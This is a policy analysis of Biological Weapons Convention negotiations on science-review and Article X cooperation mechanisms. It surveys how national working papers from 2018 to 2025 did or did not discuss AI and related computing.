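Membership would affect the quality of any advice on AI. Under the October draft, members of the Reporting Committee would come from research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations. AI companies are not on the list, although a university computer scientist could qualify. But the chairs of temporary groups could invite specialists from any relevant industry. Meetings would be closed, and outside observers would need written approval from the mechanism's chair.

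In December 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned delegations that failure to agree that week would probably delay the new measures until 2028 at the earliest, and they did not agree. If the 2027 Review Conference creates the mechanism and keeps the October timetable, a first annual report could reach governments at their 2028 meeting.

### The Article X mechanism and the state of the talks

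The Working Group has been designing a second mechanism alongside the science mechanism, for international cooperation under Article X, and CBW Events judged that neither was likely to be adopted without the other. The cooperation mechanism would select and help to pay for projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. A Steering Group of 20 states would manage it, and an Advisory Group of all states parties would approve its programme.

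The link between Article X assistance and science review is political. Countries that stress development want practical help under Article X, while countries that stress security tend to value science review as a way to understand new threats. Neither group attacked the other's priorities in the August 2025 debate on science. But because the two issues are linked, a dispute over who pays for a laboratory project can delay a body that would advise on AI.

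At the December 2025 session, delegates spent much of Thursday and nearly all of Friday on the cooperation mechanism. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund, while South Africa found voluntary payments harder to make under its financial rules than a fixed annual contribution. Delegates also disagreed over whether countries receiving help should pay part of the cost. Under the October draft, the least developed countries and small island states would have paid 5% and others 10%, and many delegations saw any such charge as a barrier. When the session closed, delegates were still working on the Steering Group and had not begun their reading of the science annex.

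The two mechanisms had come close to being approved together a year earlier. Meyer proposed a draft decision on 8 December 2024, and many delegations wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to adopt it. Russia blocked the plan on the second-to-last evening of the session, based on an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that most others rejected. Thirty-nine states later submitted a paper setting out their own interpretation.

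By August 2026 the science half was nearly finished. Delegations accepted text, presented by a facilitator from Pakistan, on how to choose topics for the Review Group. They also agreed three paragraphs on the membership of the Reporting Committee. States parties would fill vacancies at informal meetings to avoid the cost of formal ones. CBW Events does not quote the new text on topics, which may differ from the October rules. The facilitators for the Article X fund had nothing specific to report that day and promised further consultations.

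The science paragraphs still depend on agreement on the rest of the package. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned delegations on his last working day in Geneva that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The Working Group has only five days left in its mandate, at its December 2026 session.

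## National working papers before ChatGPT, 2018–2022

In one sentence of a July 2018 working paper, the United States warned that nanotechnology and automation, combined with genetic engineering, could make biological weapons easier to produce and deliver. No other national working paper from these years is known to come closer to discussing AI. The paper does not use the terms artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, bioinformatics or big data, and neither does a US paper from July 2019. For the other papers that states submitted to MX2, the only evidence is their titles and Guthrie's summaries. None of these mentions AI, but a short summary can easily omit a passing remark, so the first state to mention AI in a working paper remains unidentified.

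### Computing had been on the agenda before

States parties had once explicitly agreed to discuss computing. In 2011, the Seventh Review Conference chose "advances in enabling technologies" as a topic for 2012, covering fast methods of sequencing and synthesising DNA, "bioinformatics and computational tools", and systems biology, which studies how the parts of a living system work together. The BWC Implementation Support Unit prepared the background paper for that discussion, *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012).

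The 2017 mandate dropped this wording and named only genome editing. A negotiator who wants computing in a future text could cite the earlier wording, but it is a weak precedent because it set a discussion topic for a single year rather than recording a shared interpretation of the treaty, and it did not name AI.

The Unit continued to write background papers in the MX2 years. Lentzos notes that it prepared a general one before each of the 2019 expert meetings. In 2018 it also circulated a report on science and technology by the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, along with the Director-General's response. UNODA lists these as working papers WP.7 and WP.8, although no state sponsored them. Any remarks on AI in them would reflect the views of chemical weapons specialists rather than a position accepted by a BWC government.

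### The 2018 papers

Five states submitted papers on genome editing or related techniques in 2018. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018), Switzerland (WP.2), Australia (WP.3), the United Kingdom (WP.4) and Iran (WP.6) presented theirs under the special item on that subject. The United States introduced its paper, WP.5, under the general review of science. China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct for scientists in WP.9.

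Discussion of the genome-editing papers centred on CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen point. Switzerland's paper ranged more widely, covering progress in "DNA origami", in which researchers fold strands of DNA into three-dimensional shapes that might carry a chemical past barriers it could not cross alone. Researchers usually design these shapes on a computer, but Guthrie's summary is about the folding and its possible uses.

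The United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5, 31 July 2018) contains the fullest known passage on computing. The paper covers gene editing, metabolic pathway engineering, gene drives and gene synthesis.

The United States began by arguing that progress in gene editing by itself "may have a limited impact on the overall BW risk". Some past weapons programmes had altered natural pathogens with older methods, and newer tools could serve the same aims with fewer technical difficulties. But a weapons maker would still need to keep the agent stable, produce it on a large scale and deliver it effectively, which the United States considered the hardest parts of the work, whatever technology produced the agent.

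The United States wrote that the "convergence of other technologies (such as nanotechnology and automation)" with genetic engineering could ease production and delivery problems, which would make the misuse of gene editing more likely.

This is the convergence framing, and it concerns only risk. "Automation" could mean a robot that follows a fixed script without AI, so the sentence does not count as a mention of AI. But the reasoning resembles later warnings about AI, in which a technique of limited danger becomes more dangerous once another technology removes the practical obstacles to using it.

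The next paragraph is on metabolic pathway engineering, which can turn microbes into producers of fuels or medicines. The United States called it technically challenging and wrote that it requires "sophisticated tools for rational design and complex computation". Computation is one of the difficulties here, and it keeps some people out. Later concerns about AI are instead about software that does the difficult part for the user.

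In the same sentence, the United States also warned that as genetic engineering tools improve and become more accessible, someone could build a platform for making drugs, toxins or other chemicals outside the usual controls. The passage covers both benefit and risk, and does not fit neatly into any of the five framings. "Rational design" is close to the design-tool framing, but the United States did not describe a model that learns from biological data and proposes new sequences.

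Computing is also present elsewhere in the paper, without being a subject of its own:

- Gene synthesis companies increasingly offered customers design tools, for example to adjust a gene so that it works well in the organism that will receive it.
- Many of these companies screened orders for security concerns, which in practice means using software to compare the requested DNA with known sequences.
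- Researchers had used models to predict how a gene drive would spread. The predictions ranged from success to failure as the target population evolved resistance.
- The sequences of most known human viruses were already in public online databases.

The passage on gene synthesis is the most relevant to chatbots, although it isn't about software. The United States wrote that information about viruses was easy to obtain, but that turning a synthesised genome into a working organism took time and considerable expertise. It warned against overstating how easy that step was. The concern about language models is that they could supply some of the missing expertise.

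The paper's title gives no hint of automation or computation, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2018) introduced the paper in its daily report as being "on recent advances in gene editing". A search of titles and summaries would have missed both references.

### Whose view a national paper records

Gigi Gronvall, Diane DiEuliis and Amanda Moodie wrote the 2018 US paper, and Gronvall spoke to the meeting (Gronvall 2018, *Senior Scholar Gigi Gronvall, PhD, presents emerging biotechnologies paper*). Gronvall worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and DiEuliis and Moodie at the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. Three of the paper's footnotes cite articles that DiEuliis and Gronvall had written together. The three writers' existing research probably influenced which technologies the paper covered.

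The US government submitted the paper under its own name, so it accepted the text as its position, and other delegations could quote it back to the United States. The government did not necessarily want to emphasize every point, but the paper states its view explicitly in a few places. For example, "The United States considers" that the potential for misuse is not unique to gene editing, and it "welcomes" further international discussion.

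By contrast, the paper mentions automation only as an example in parentheses and does not return to it. The conclusion calls for national biosafety and biosecurity policies and for governments to harmonise practices such as the screening of gene synthesis orders. A working paper can show that a government was willing to put its name to a statement, but not whether officials thought the statement mattered.

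The lack of papers from most other states is even weaker evidence. The Arms Control Association reported that only a few delegations in 2018, such as those of Australia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, had the technical expertise to submit papers and make presentations. Guthrie found that few delegations were willing to speak about science at all. Most governments did not submit a paper on AI, but most did not submit one on genome editing, the meeting's special topic, either.

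### Methods for judging risk, 2019

The 2019 meeting received seven papers. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum in WP.1, and a corrected version added Chile as a co-sponsor. Australia wrote about synthetic biology in WP.4, Iran about scientific developments generally in WP.5, and the United Kingdom about risk assessment in WP.6. Venezuela submitted WP.7 on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

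Switzerland's WP.2 is perhaps the most likely of the seven to contain an early mention of AI. Its title covers scientific developments in general and their benefits and risks. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019), it also included conclusions from the 2018 "Spiez Convergence" conference. In the meeting, however, Switzerland again used CRISPR as its example. New findings suggested that the technique could make genomes unstable in the long term, which might change the balance between its risks and benefits. Guthrie's summary does not mention AI.

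The United States' *Approaches to Risk and Benefit Assessment for Advances in the Life Sciences* (WP.3, 11 July 2019) contains none of the search terms, not even automation or computation. The closest phrase is in the introduction, which gives three reasons why new biological tools could change the threat: their accessibility, their rapid development and their "convergence with advances in other fields". This again presents convergence as a source of risk, but does not specify the other fields.

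The paper is mainly about how to decide which technologies deserve attention. One method it describes is a framework that the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker developed in 2012. The analyst first estimates a technology's risk from how accessible it is, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm could follow and how soon. The analyst then considers how far governments could control the technology. This depends on whether it consists of physical objects or information, how mature it is, how much it converges with other technologies, how fast it advances and how widely it has spread.

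These criteria would raise problems if applied to AI. Once a developer publishes a model, people in many countries can copy it, and a government cannot stop a file at the border as it might stop laboratory equipment. In 2019, the United States presented the framework as a way to think about biotechnology and did not connect it to AI.

A more recent framework from the US National Academies includes a technology's ease of use, its convergence with other technologies and the user's access to expertise. These factors would apply to both a chatbot that gives laboratory advice and a model that proposes proteins. Although the paper does not mention AI, its methods were broad enough to cover it years before governments were considering ChatGPT.

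The United States also complained that analyses built on imagined scenarios suffer from a lack of real cases and from "excessive imagination not calibrated to likelihood". It preferred to weigh scientific evidence and data. The paper may leave out AI simply because it is about methods and spends little time on any particular technology, though a government wary of speculation also had some reason to wait before listing AI as a threat.

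In the paper, the United States came closer to the question of who uses the tools when it noted that biotechnology was spreading into engineering and manufacturing, "where non-biologists are using advanced biotechnological tools". It made this point to argue for consulting businesses, citizens and policymakers about risk, and did not discuss whether software might help an untrained person cause harm.

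The chair's summary of the same meeting mentions AI, probably based on speeches and slides. AI entered the official record in 2019 this way, although no national paper is known to have mentioned it.

### The papers for the postponed meeting

By 24 August 2021, states had published ten papers for the postponed third MX2. Guthrie's account of the meeting covers twelve papers and appears in CBW Events' *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021), a collection of daily reports. The papers' symbols all begin with BWC/MSP/2020/MX.2 because the meeting was originally planned for 2020.

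| Paper | Sponsor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| WP.1 | United States | Governance of advances in the life sciences |
| WP.2 | Belgium and nine others | International standard for managing laboratory risks |
| WP.3 | United Kingdom | Guiding principles for biological risk assessment |
| WP.4 | Russia | Scientific Advisory Committee, updating a 2015 proposal |
| WP.5 | Germany | Options for reviewing science |
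| WP.6 | China and Pakistan, with Brazil | Tianjin Guidelines on codes of conduct |
| WP.7 | United States | Scientific and technological advisory process |
| WP.8 | United States | Workshop of G7 experts on laboratory risks |
| WP.9 | United States | Scientific advances that helped against COVID-19 |
| WP.10 | Switzerland | Science review and laboratory risk management |
| WP.11 | Iran | Science review |
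| WP.12 | Cuba | Scientific advances as grounds for a legally binding instrument |

Guthrie's summary of these papers does not mention AI, and most of their subjects gave little reason to discuss it. Five of the twelve dealt at least partly with how to organise science reviews. Others concerned laboratory standards, risk management or codes of conduct. Only the US paper on COVID-19 and the Cuban paper came under the heading of scientific developments, and Cuba cited these developments to argue for a new legal instrument.

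National papers had already turned toward the design of an advisory mechanism by 2021. The first of the three MX2 meetings had a cluster of papers on one technology, and the last had a cluster on institutions. This weakens the argument that particular technologies received limited attention after 2022 because the Working Group spent much of its time on the design of an advisory mechanism.

The US papers followed a plan that may help explain why they do not mention AI. Lohman (2020), in *Governance for Advances in the Life Sciences*, presented the contents of WP.1 for the State Department at a webinar on 29 October 2020. In the slides, Lohman asks which advances are of concern, how to assess the weapons risk and what options exist for managing it. The US papers of 2018, 2019 and 2020 addressed these questions in that order. The list of technologies came from the 2018 paper, and the 2019 paper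 repeated it as a summary of what states parties had assessed. If the later work was about assessing and managing the risks on that list, there was no obvious stage at which to add AI.

The United States presented the contents of WP.1 at the webinar about ten months before delegates discussed the paper in Geneva. In comparisons with later years, using the date of the meeting can therefore make a paper's view of technology look more recent than it is.

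The US paper on COVID-19 (WP.9) is the most likely to have treated computing as a benefit. Laboratories used software throughout the pandemic to compare virus sequences, and a paper on useful scientific advances could easily have mentioned this. If it did, it might belong to the bioinformatics framing, but Guthrie's one-sentence summary refers only to "recent advances in the life sciences".

Two of the papers on science review came with material from outside government. Germany's WP.5 accompanied a presentation by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2021) opens with the observation that "biology and other converging disciplines" had advanced considerably since 1972. The US paper, WP.7, had an annex on seminars that the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, had run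 with US government funding. A remark on AI in such an annex would be weaker evidence of a government's view than one in the paper itself, because it might record only a seminar participant's opinion.

In these years, "convergence" could mean something other than AI. In a preview of the 2021 meeting, Guthrie called the convergence of biology and chemistry the most notable case. His example of an advance that had outpaced the Convention's arrangements was CRISPR, which was unknown to delegates at the 2011 Review Conference but in use in many laboratories five years later. When he made a similar argument in August 2025, his own example was AI.

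Judging by their titles, the papers for the annual meeting in November 2021 had even less to do with AI. Nine papers that UNODA lists cover subjects such as assistance after an attack, voluntary transparency exercises, gender equality and the Tianjin Guidelines. Russia submitted three of these, including a proposal on how to carry out Article VI.

### Papers for the Ninth Review Conference

The preparatory committee for the 2022 conference asked the Implementation Support Unit in April 2022 for a background document on science, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This was in addition to eight other background papers, on subjects such as finances, compliance and past agreements. States parties submitted twelve working papers to the committee.

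The Unit's document should have been a natural place to mention AI, because it covered new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention. But even a long passage on AI would have had limited standing, because the Unit can inform states parties about a technology but cannot take a position for any of them. The committee's request shows only that governments wanted an overview of recent science before they met.

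None of the 65 national papers for the conference itself mentions AI or computing in its title. The last, WP.65, bears most directly on science review, as it contains draft terms of reference and procedural rules for a scientific advisory process. The InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept Trieste Meeting Report* (2024) cites it, together with the 2021 US paper WP.7, as background to the 2024 rehearsal in Trieste. Terms of reference normally set out who will sit on a body and how it will work, and leave the choice of subjects for later, so even if WP.65 does not mention AI, its sponsors may have been interested in the subject. The scientists at the rehearsal were still able to choose AI as their topic.

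### The baseline for comparison

These papers provide little basis for comparing national papers before and after ChatGPT. The confirmed wording comes from one country and consists of two references to convergence, both about risk, and one to computation as a technical requirement. None of it discusses language models or describes a model that proposes new biological sequences. There is also no firm evidence that bioinformatics was a regular theme of national papers between 2018 and 2022. The clearest example of that older term is in the agreed topic for 2012. If chatbots feature heavily in later national papers, they may have filled a gap rather than replaced an established way of talking about computers.

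| Meeting | National papers identified | Full text searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX2, 2018 | 6 | 1 (United States, WP.5) | No AI; one reference each to "automation" and "complex computation" in the main text |
| MX2, 2019 | 7 | 1 (United States, WP.3) | No AI or other search term; "convergence with advances in other fields" |
| MX2, "2020" | 12 | 0 | No AI in Guthrie's summaries |
| Ninth Review Conference, 2022 | 65 | 0 | No AI or computing in the titles |

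The three MX2 meetings account for 25 of these papers. A full-text search of two of them found no mention of AI. This report treats the other 23, and the 65 from the Review Conference, as unsearched, so they may mention AI.

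## National working papers after ChatGPT, 2023–2025

None of the 34 working papers from the Working Group's August 2023 and August 2024 sessions has AI in its title. Iran's statement to the December 2025 Meeting of States Parties, the only national text from these years searched in full, does not mention AI either. In the August 2023 debate, however, delegates cited AI more often than any other outside discipline, according to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023). If governments also wrote about AI, they probably did so in papers with general titles, much as the United States put its 2018 remark on automation in a paper about gene editing.

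The search terms for these years are the earlier ones plus "large language model", "generative", "foundation model" (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), "frontier" (the industry's word for the most capable models) and "biological design tool".

### The science papers of August 2023

The Working Group's session of 7–18 August 2023 was the first after ChatGPT's release at which governments could submit papers on science. They submitted 27 papers. Judging by UNODA's list of titles, eight were about science or how to review it.

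| Paper | Sponsor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| WP.4 | United States | Scientific advances, as background for discussing measures |
| WP.8 | United Kingdom | Examples of developments that a review process could examine |
| WP.9 | United Kingdom | Elements of a science review process |
| WP.12 | Iran | Advances in biology and the need to make them available to developing countries |
| WP.15 | Russia | Challenges from synthetic biology |
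| WP.16 | Russia | Scientific Advisory Committee |
| WP.19 | Iran | Science review mechanism |
| WP.27 | Azerbaijan, for the Non-Aligned Movement | Measures on scientific developments |

Synthetic biology is the only technology named in these titles, and it was already a familiar topic at the MX2 meetings. The Russian title refers to "practical approaches" to the challenges synthetic biology raises, so the paper was probably about risk, but the title doesn't show whether Russia connected those risks with computing.

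CBW Events reported that delegates referred most often to WP.4, WP.8 and WP.12 when discussing science, and to WP.9, WP.16 and WP.19 when discussing the proposed mechanism. These six papers came from four governments. Any passage on AI in the first three would have reached a wide audience, because other delegations were reading and answering them.

The United States surveyed recent science in both its 2018 paper and its 2023 paper, WP.4. The 2018 title limited the subject to gene editing and synthesis, but the 2023 title sets no limit. As a general survey written eight months after ChatGPT's release, WP.4 is one of the papers most likely to mention AI, though its broad title doesn't prove that it does.

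The United Kingdom made its case in two papers. WP.9, four pages long, set out what a review process should include. WP.8, eight pages long, came out on 7 August, the day the session opened, according to a catalogue kept by CBW Events. Its title calls the developments it covers "examples" relevant to a new review process, so the British government chose them to show what such a process would be for. If AI is among the examples, the United Kingdom thought that AI deserved regular study, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI had already made biological weapons easier to build.

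CBW Events lists Iran's WP.12 both among the papers on science and among the thirteen on cooperation under Article X, because its title pairs advances in biology with an "urgent need" to make them as widely available as possible to developing countries. This approach treats a new technology mainly as something that richer countries have and others lack. A passage on AI in such a paper would probably be about access to AI's benefits. The titles of the other five papers that delegates cited most give no such indication.

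AI was prominent in the debate, which makes it more likely that at least one of these papers mentioned it. This is not proof, because most delegates would have heard of ChatGPT from the news by August 2023 and could have brought up AI without reading about it in a working paper.

### One science paper per session in 2024

After that first group, governments submitted few working papers on science. CBW Events counts one relevant paper at the August 2024 session (WP.6, from the United Kingdom) and one at the December 2024 session (WP.17, from the European Union).

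The drop probably occurred because delegations were now negotiating over the science mechanism's design. A government with a view on committee sizes could put it to the diplomats drafting the text and had no need to submit a paper. In August 2024 the discussion of science began early because the previous topic had finished ahead of schedule, but it still centred on the mechanism, according to CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024). Lack of time does not explain the drop. In March 2023 the Working Group had allotted eight of its 60 planned days to scientific developments and two more to the mechanism. By late 2024 it had spent more time on science and cooperation than on compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

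States submitted seven papers to that session. On UNODA's list, five are about assistance under Article VII. Russia proposed mobile biomedical units, for example, and France and India proposed a database for assistance. The United Kingdom wrote three of the seven, including the only one on science.

The title of the British WP.6 describes its subject as advances "worthy of review". The approach is the same as in 2023, with new or updated examples. A national paper suits such a list because the United Kingdom, unlike the Working Group's drafters, could name AI without anyone's permission and could drop or replace an example the following year.

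The daily report that introduced the 2024 discussion describes the British paper and mentions AI. The remark on AI is Guthrie's own commentary in CBW Events, which he reused in August 2025, so it is not evidence that the United Kingdom had written about AI.

The European Union is not a party to the Convention, but its common positions in disarmament meetings need the agreement of all 27 member governments. A sentence on AI in the Union's paper, WP.17, would therefore carry more political weight, as a sign of shared concern, than the same sentence from one country.

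### Papers on compliance and national law

Two of the five framings would fit in papers that are not about science. A proposal to use AI to check declarations (the treaty-tool framing) belongs in a paper on compliance, and a worry about members of the public misusing chatbots belongs in one on national implementation, because Article IV leaves private misuse to national law.

Three papers from the December 2023 session dealt with compliance or the Working Group's overall task. The United Kingdom submitted a three-page paper on building confidence that states comply. A group of states set out considerations for reopening the discussion of verification. The United States explained its general approach in a paper whose revised version UNODA dates to 4 January 2024.

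The United States' *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* opens with a quotation from President Joseph Biden, dated October 2022, that pledges to deter state biological weapons programmes and prevent terrorists from acquiring such weapons. It then recalls a question that Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins put to the Ninth Review Conference. Both passages date from the last months of 2022, though the paper was submitted a year after ChatGPT's release, which shows how slowly the language of such documents can change. The quotation also shows that the American government was worried about terrorists acquiring biological weapons before ChatGPT was released, so a later paper that linked AI to terrorism would be adding a new means to an existing concern.

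By late 2024, the United States and six other countries had written another paper on compliance. The Arms Control Association still described discussion of that topic as more conceptual than discussion of the other topics. Early debates of this kind are about what verification should mean and whether it is possible, and specific tools such as AI tend to come up later. The American plan for AI-assisted verification followed in 2025.

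Russia used compliance papers to make accusations. In WP.25 of August 2023, it questioned the United States and Ukraine about laboratories on Ukrainian territory, as part of what SIPRI called a campaign to undermine the international architecture against biological weapons. Governments have little reason to discuss software in such papers, so counting them lowers the share of documents that mention AI, regardless of how interested governments are in the subject.

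In August 2023, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the United Kingdom each submitted a paper on national arrangements. The three-page British paper covered the United Kingdom's 2023 biological security strategy. Two years later, India and the United States submitted a joint paper on the same topic. In its *Statement* (2025), delivered on 19 August, India told the Working Group that the joint paper's central idea was "simple but urgent", and began its explanation with advances in science.

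The phrase "advances in science" could mean AI, gene editing or both, but it matters less than the partnership between India and the United States. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, many of whose members distrust Western controls on technology, and the United States is home to several of the leading AI companies. If the two agreed on how national law should deal with a fast-moving field, they did so on a question that usually divides their groups. A government would also use national law to impose duties on a company that offers a chatbot.

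### Counting the papers of December 2025

The 2025 Meeting of States Parties ought to provide the best sample. Russia's objection prevented the general debate, so governments submitted in writing the statements they would otherwise have read aloud. Each statement gives a government a page or two to raise whatever it considers most important, so a reference to AI would be a deliberate choice.

The Biological Weapons Convention's draft report of the meeting lists 44 papers by sponsor and language. Sorting the list gives these figures:

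| Feature | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Listed | 44 |
| Submitted by one state alone | 38, from 33 states |
| Submitted by or for several states | 6 |
| Not available in English | 5 |
| Full text searched | 1 (Iran) |
| Found to mention AI | 0 |

Only one text has been searched, so the number of papers that mention AI could be anywhere from 0 to 43. One text is too little to calculate the share of papers that mention AI or to break them down by author or framing. The list still shows what a complete count would have to deal with.

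A government may leave AI out of a short statement partly because it needs the room for the Working Group, the budget, the war in Ukraine or sanctions. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*, a catalogue of documents, lists seven of the statements. The British one is one page long, and those of the Gambia, Uganda, Ukraine, the United States, Venezuela and the Non-Aligned Movement are two pages each.

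Some of the 44 papers are not debate statements. Kyrgyzstan's WP.6 describes the country's efforts to implement the Convention, and WP.7, from China and Malaysia, is about a regional workshop in Guangzhou in November 2025. UNODA dates WP.7 to 4 February 2026, seven weeks after the meeting closed.

A search for "artificial intelligence" would also miss papers that were not submitted in English. Oman and Saudi Arabia submitted papers only in Arabic, Nicaragua and Venezuela only in Spanish, and Senegal only in French. The search would therefore undercount the developing countries whose views on access to technology are most relevant to Article X.

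The number of papers that mention AI can also differ from the number of governments that raised it. Finland submitted its own statement and joined two other papers: WP.8, which Ireland submitted for several dozen states including itself, and WP.24, which came from the 27 members of the European Union. If all three mentioned AI, a simple tally would count Finland three times. A sentence on AI in the Non-Aligned Movement's paper would count only once, although that paper represented a large part of the membership. A fair count would report both the number of papers and the number of states they represented.

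Of the 119 delegations at the meeting, 32 submitted at least one paper alone. Kyrgyzstan also did, though the report does not list it as a participant. Russia submitted five papers, more than any other country, including one on behalf of itself and 17 other states.

The text searched was the statement by Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2025), which almost certainly corresponds to WP.23. At five pages, it is longer than any of the seven statements in the catalogue, but it contains none of the search terms. Bahreini referred to rapid advances in "biotechnology, genetic engineering, and other life sciences" but did not mention computing, even as a field converging with biology. The rest of the statement is about Article X, sanctions, attacks on Iranian biological and health facilities in June 2025, membership of the treaty in the Middle East, and the need for a legally binding instrument.

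This is poor evidence of Iran's views on AI, because its delegation's priority that month was to condemn attacks on its laboratories.

The statements of December 2023 can be compared because they are the same kind of document. The United States (2023) opened with the UN Secretary-General's warning that biological weapons are not "the product of science fiction". The United Kingdom (2023) listed four things that were changing biological risks: COVID-19, globalisation, climate change and "advancing technologies". It attributed this view to many delegations in the Working Group. The British passage does not name AI, even though delegates had discussed it by name four months earlier. "Advancing technologies" may well have been meant to include AI, but a search for particular terms would miss it.

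### Misuse, benefits and silence

The clearest written warning by a government appears outside the working papers, in a collection of contributions that UNODA (2026) published in January 2026. The contributor, apparently a state, wrote that AI and automation were speeding up progress in biotechnology, and that this progress had made very harmful pathogens easier "to design and manipulate". It added that work that once needed a state's resources could now take place in "small laboratories with minimal oversight".

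This is mainly the convergence framing, though the word "design" hints at the design-tool framing. It resembles the American passage of 2018 but differs in three ways. It pairs automation with AI rather than nanotechnology. It refers to design and manipulation, while the United States had written that convergence could ease production and delivery. The later contributor also presents as having already happened a change that the United States described as possible.

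The passage does not adequately support that last step. Easier design does not remove the obstacles in production and delivery that the American paper had stressed, and a small laboratory that can alter a pathogen may still be unable to overcome them. The contributor refers to small laboratories and does not mention chatbots or untrained people who get instructions from a computer.

Other states seem to have raised similar concerns orally. In a collection of young people's reflections on the Convention, Sasi Kumar and Chinchilla-Adell wrote that states parties in the Working Group had identified synthetic biology and AI as "key challenges". They did not name the states. Like Nikolaichik's 2019 summary, their wording pairs AI with an older technology, and there is again no sign that chatbots had become a separate topic.

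Other governments emphasise benefits and equal access. The clearest example among the science papers is WP.12 of 2023, in whose title Iran calls for advances to reach developing countries urgently. In a paper for the December 2023 annual meeting, Russia addressed the quality of assistance, complaining that traditional cooperation served "the interests of the helper" and often amounted to building a laboratory and giving minimal training in how to maintain it (Russian Federation, 2023).

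Both complaints extend easily to AI, though neither depends on it. A ministry given access to a biological design model still needs people who can judge its designs, a laboratory to test them and computers to run the model. If a donor provides only access, Russia's criticism of laboratory buildings also applies to software.

Member states can't be sorted into fixed camps by whether they emphasize misuse or access. Iran wrote about access to new science in 2023 but left AI out of its 2025 statement, so its classification depends on the document. A government may also warn about misuse in one paragraph and ask for technology in the next, and the 2019 summary combined the two in the same way for AI. By far the largest group is the states that submitted nothing, and there is no reliable way to tell which were indifferent, which lacked the staff to write a paper, and which were content with what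 their regional group had written.

### Whether controls on AI would amount to technology denial

Article X gives states parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Delegations have disagreed for years about what this requires. According to CBW Events, some hold that economic sanctions and the refusal of export licences for peaceful purposes are incompatible with the article. Others answer that the same materials and technologies can contribute to a weapons programme, which makes them difficult to control.

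None of the papers identified for 2023–2025 is known to apply this argument to AI by name, but it extends to AI easily. A protein design model has peaceful uses, such as vaccine development. If a government let its own laboratories use the model but forbade the developer to serve laboratories in Iran, it would be withholding a peaceful technology from another state party because of the user's location. On Iran's reading of Article X, that would be a violation, just as withholding a fermenter for the same reason would be.

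In his statement, Bahreini made this argument in general terms. He called restrictions such as sanctions "clearly incompatible" with Article X and said that the states responsible were obliged to remove them without delay. He also wanted any new cooperation mechanism to have the power to identify obstacles to cooperation, including unilateral coercive measures. With that power, the mechanism could consider a refusal to share an AI model as an obstacle.

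Supporters of controls would reply that the Convention also forbids states parties, in Article III, to help anyone make biological weapons. A model that proposes vaccine proteins may also be able to propose toxins, and the developer cannot inspect a distant laboratory to find out which of the two its staff want. Supporters can therefore argue that controls carry out that article without violating another. In the case of AI, they can add that nobody can take back a model once a user has downloaded it.

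Iran supports some restrictions. In the same statement, Bahreini urged states parties not to transfer biological agents, equipment or related technologies to countries outside the treaty, in a passage aimed at a non-signatory in the Middle East. He also said that a legally binding instrument would "regulate multilateral and agreed export controls". Iran therefore accepts that technology can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it objects to individual governments deciding on their own who may receive it. A control on AI that states parties had agreed together would be much harder to attack under Article X than one imposed by the United States or the European Union.

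The kind of control also matters. If a chatbot refuses to tell anyone how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that may inconvenience legitimate researchers, but it does not discriminate between countries. A rule that blocks users by nationality does discriminate. Safeguards that give fuller access to approved institutions look neutral, but if approval requires certificates or references that are common in rich countries and rare elsewhere, the effect could be close to a ban on poorer countries. Article X binds states, so it does not directly cover a company's restrictions on its own product unless a government ordered them.

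One way to lower the tension is to pair safeguards for AI with equitable access for the Global South, as one expert recommended in UNIDIR (2026). The same expert proposed extending voluntary codes of conduct to "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology", arguing that the Tianjin Guidelines were written mostly for laboratory workers and that computer scientists and AI engineers often have no training in biosecurity.

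A code of conduct sets standards of responsible behavior for individuals and withholds nothing from any country, so the denial objection hardly applies. It is also weak protection, since anyone can ignore a voluntary code. Because the proposal comes from an expert, it shows only that the idea was available to delegations by January 2026. The recommendation offers wording for particular paragraphs of the Working Group's draft, but a government would have to adopt it before it could advance.

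### Before and after ChatGPT

The next table uses the same columns as the one for 2018–2022. Where no full list of papers is at hand, the highest known paper number gives a minimum count.

| Meeting | National papers identified | Full text searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group, August 2023 | 27 | 0 | No AI in the titles; synthetic biology named once |
| Working Group, December 2023 | At least 9 | 0 | No AI in three known titles |
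| Meeting of States Parties, 2023 | At least 11 | 0 | "Advancing technologies" in the British statement |
| Working Group, August 2024 | 7 | 0 | No AI in the titles |
| Working Group, December 2024 | At least 17 | 0 | One science paper, from the European Union |
| Meeting of States Parties, 2024 | At least 21 | 0 | No AI in the one known title |
| Working Group, August 2025 | At least 1 | 0 | Joint paper by India and the United States on national implementation |
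| Working Group, December 2025 | 4 | 0 | Titles not established |
| Meeting of States Parties, 2025 | 44 | 1 (Iran) | No AI or other search term |

This table lists at least 141 papers. The earlier table listed 90, of which two had been searched in full. AI appears in neither of the two searched papers from before ChatGPT, nor in the one searched paper from afterwards. So few papers were searched that comparing the two periods is almost worthless.

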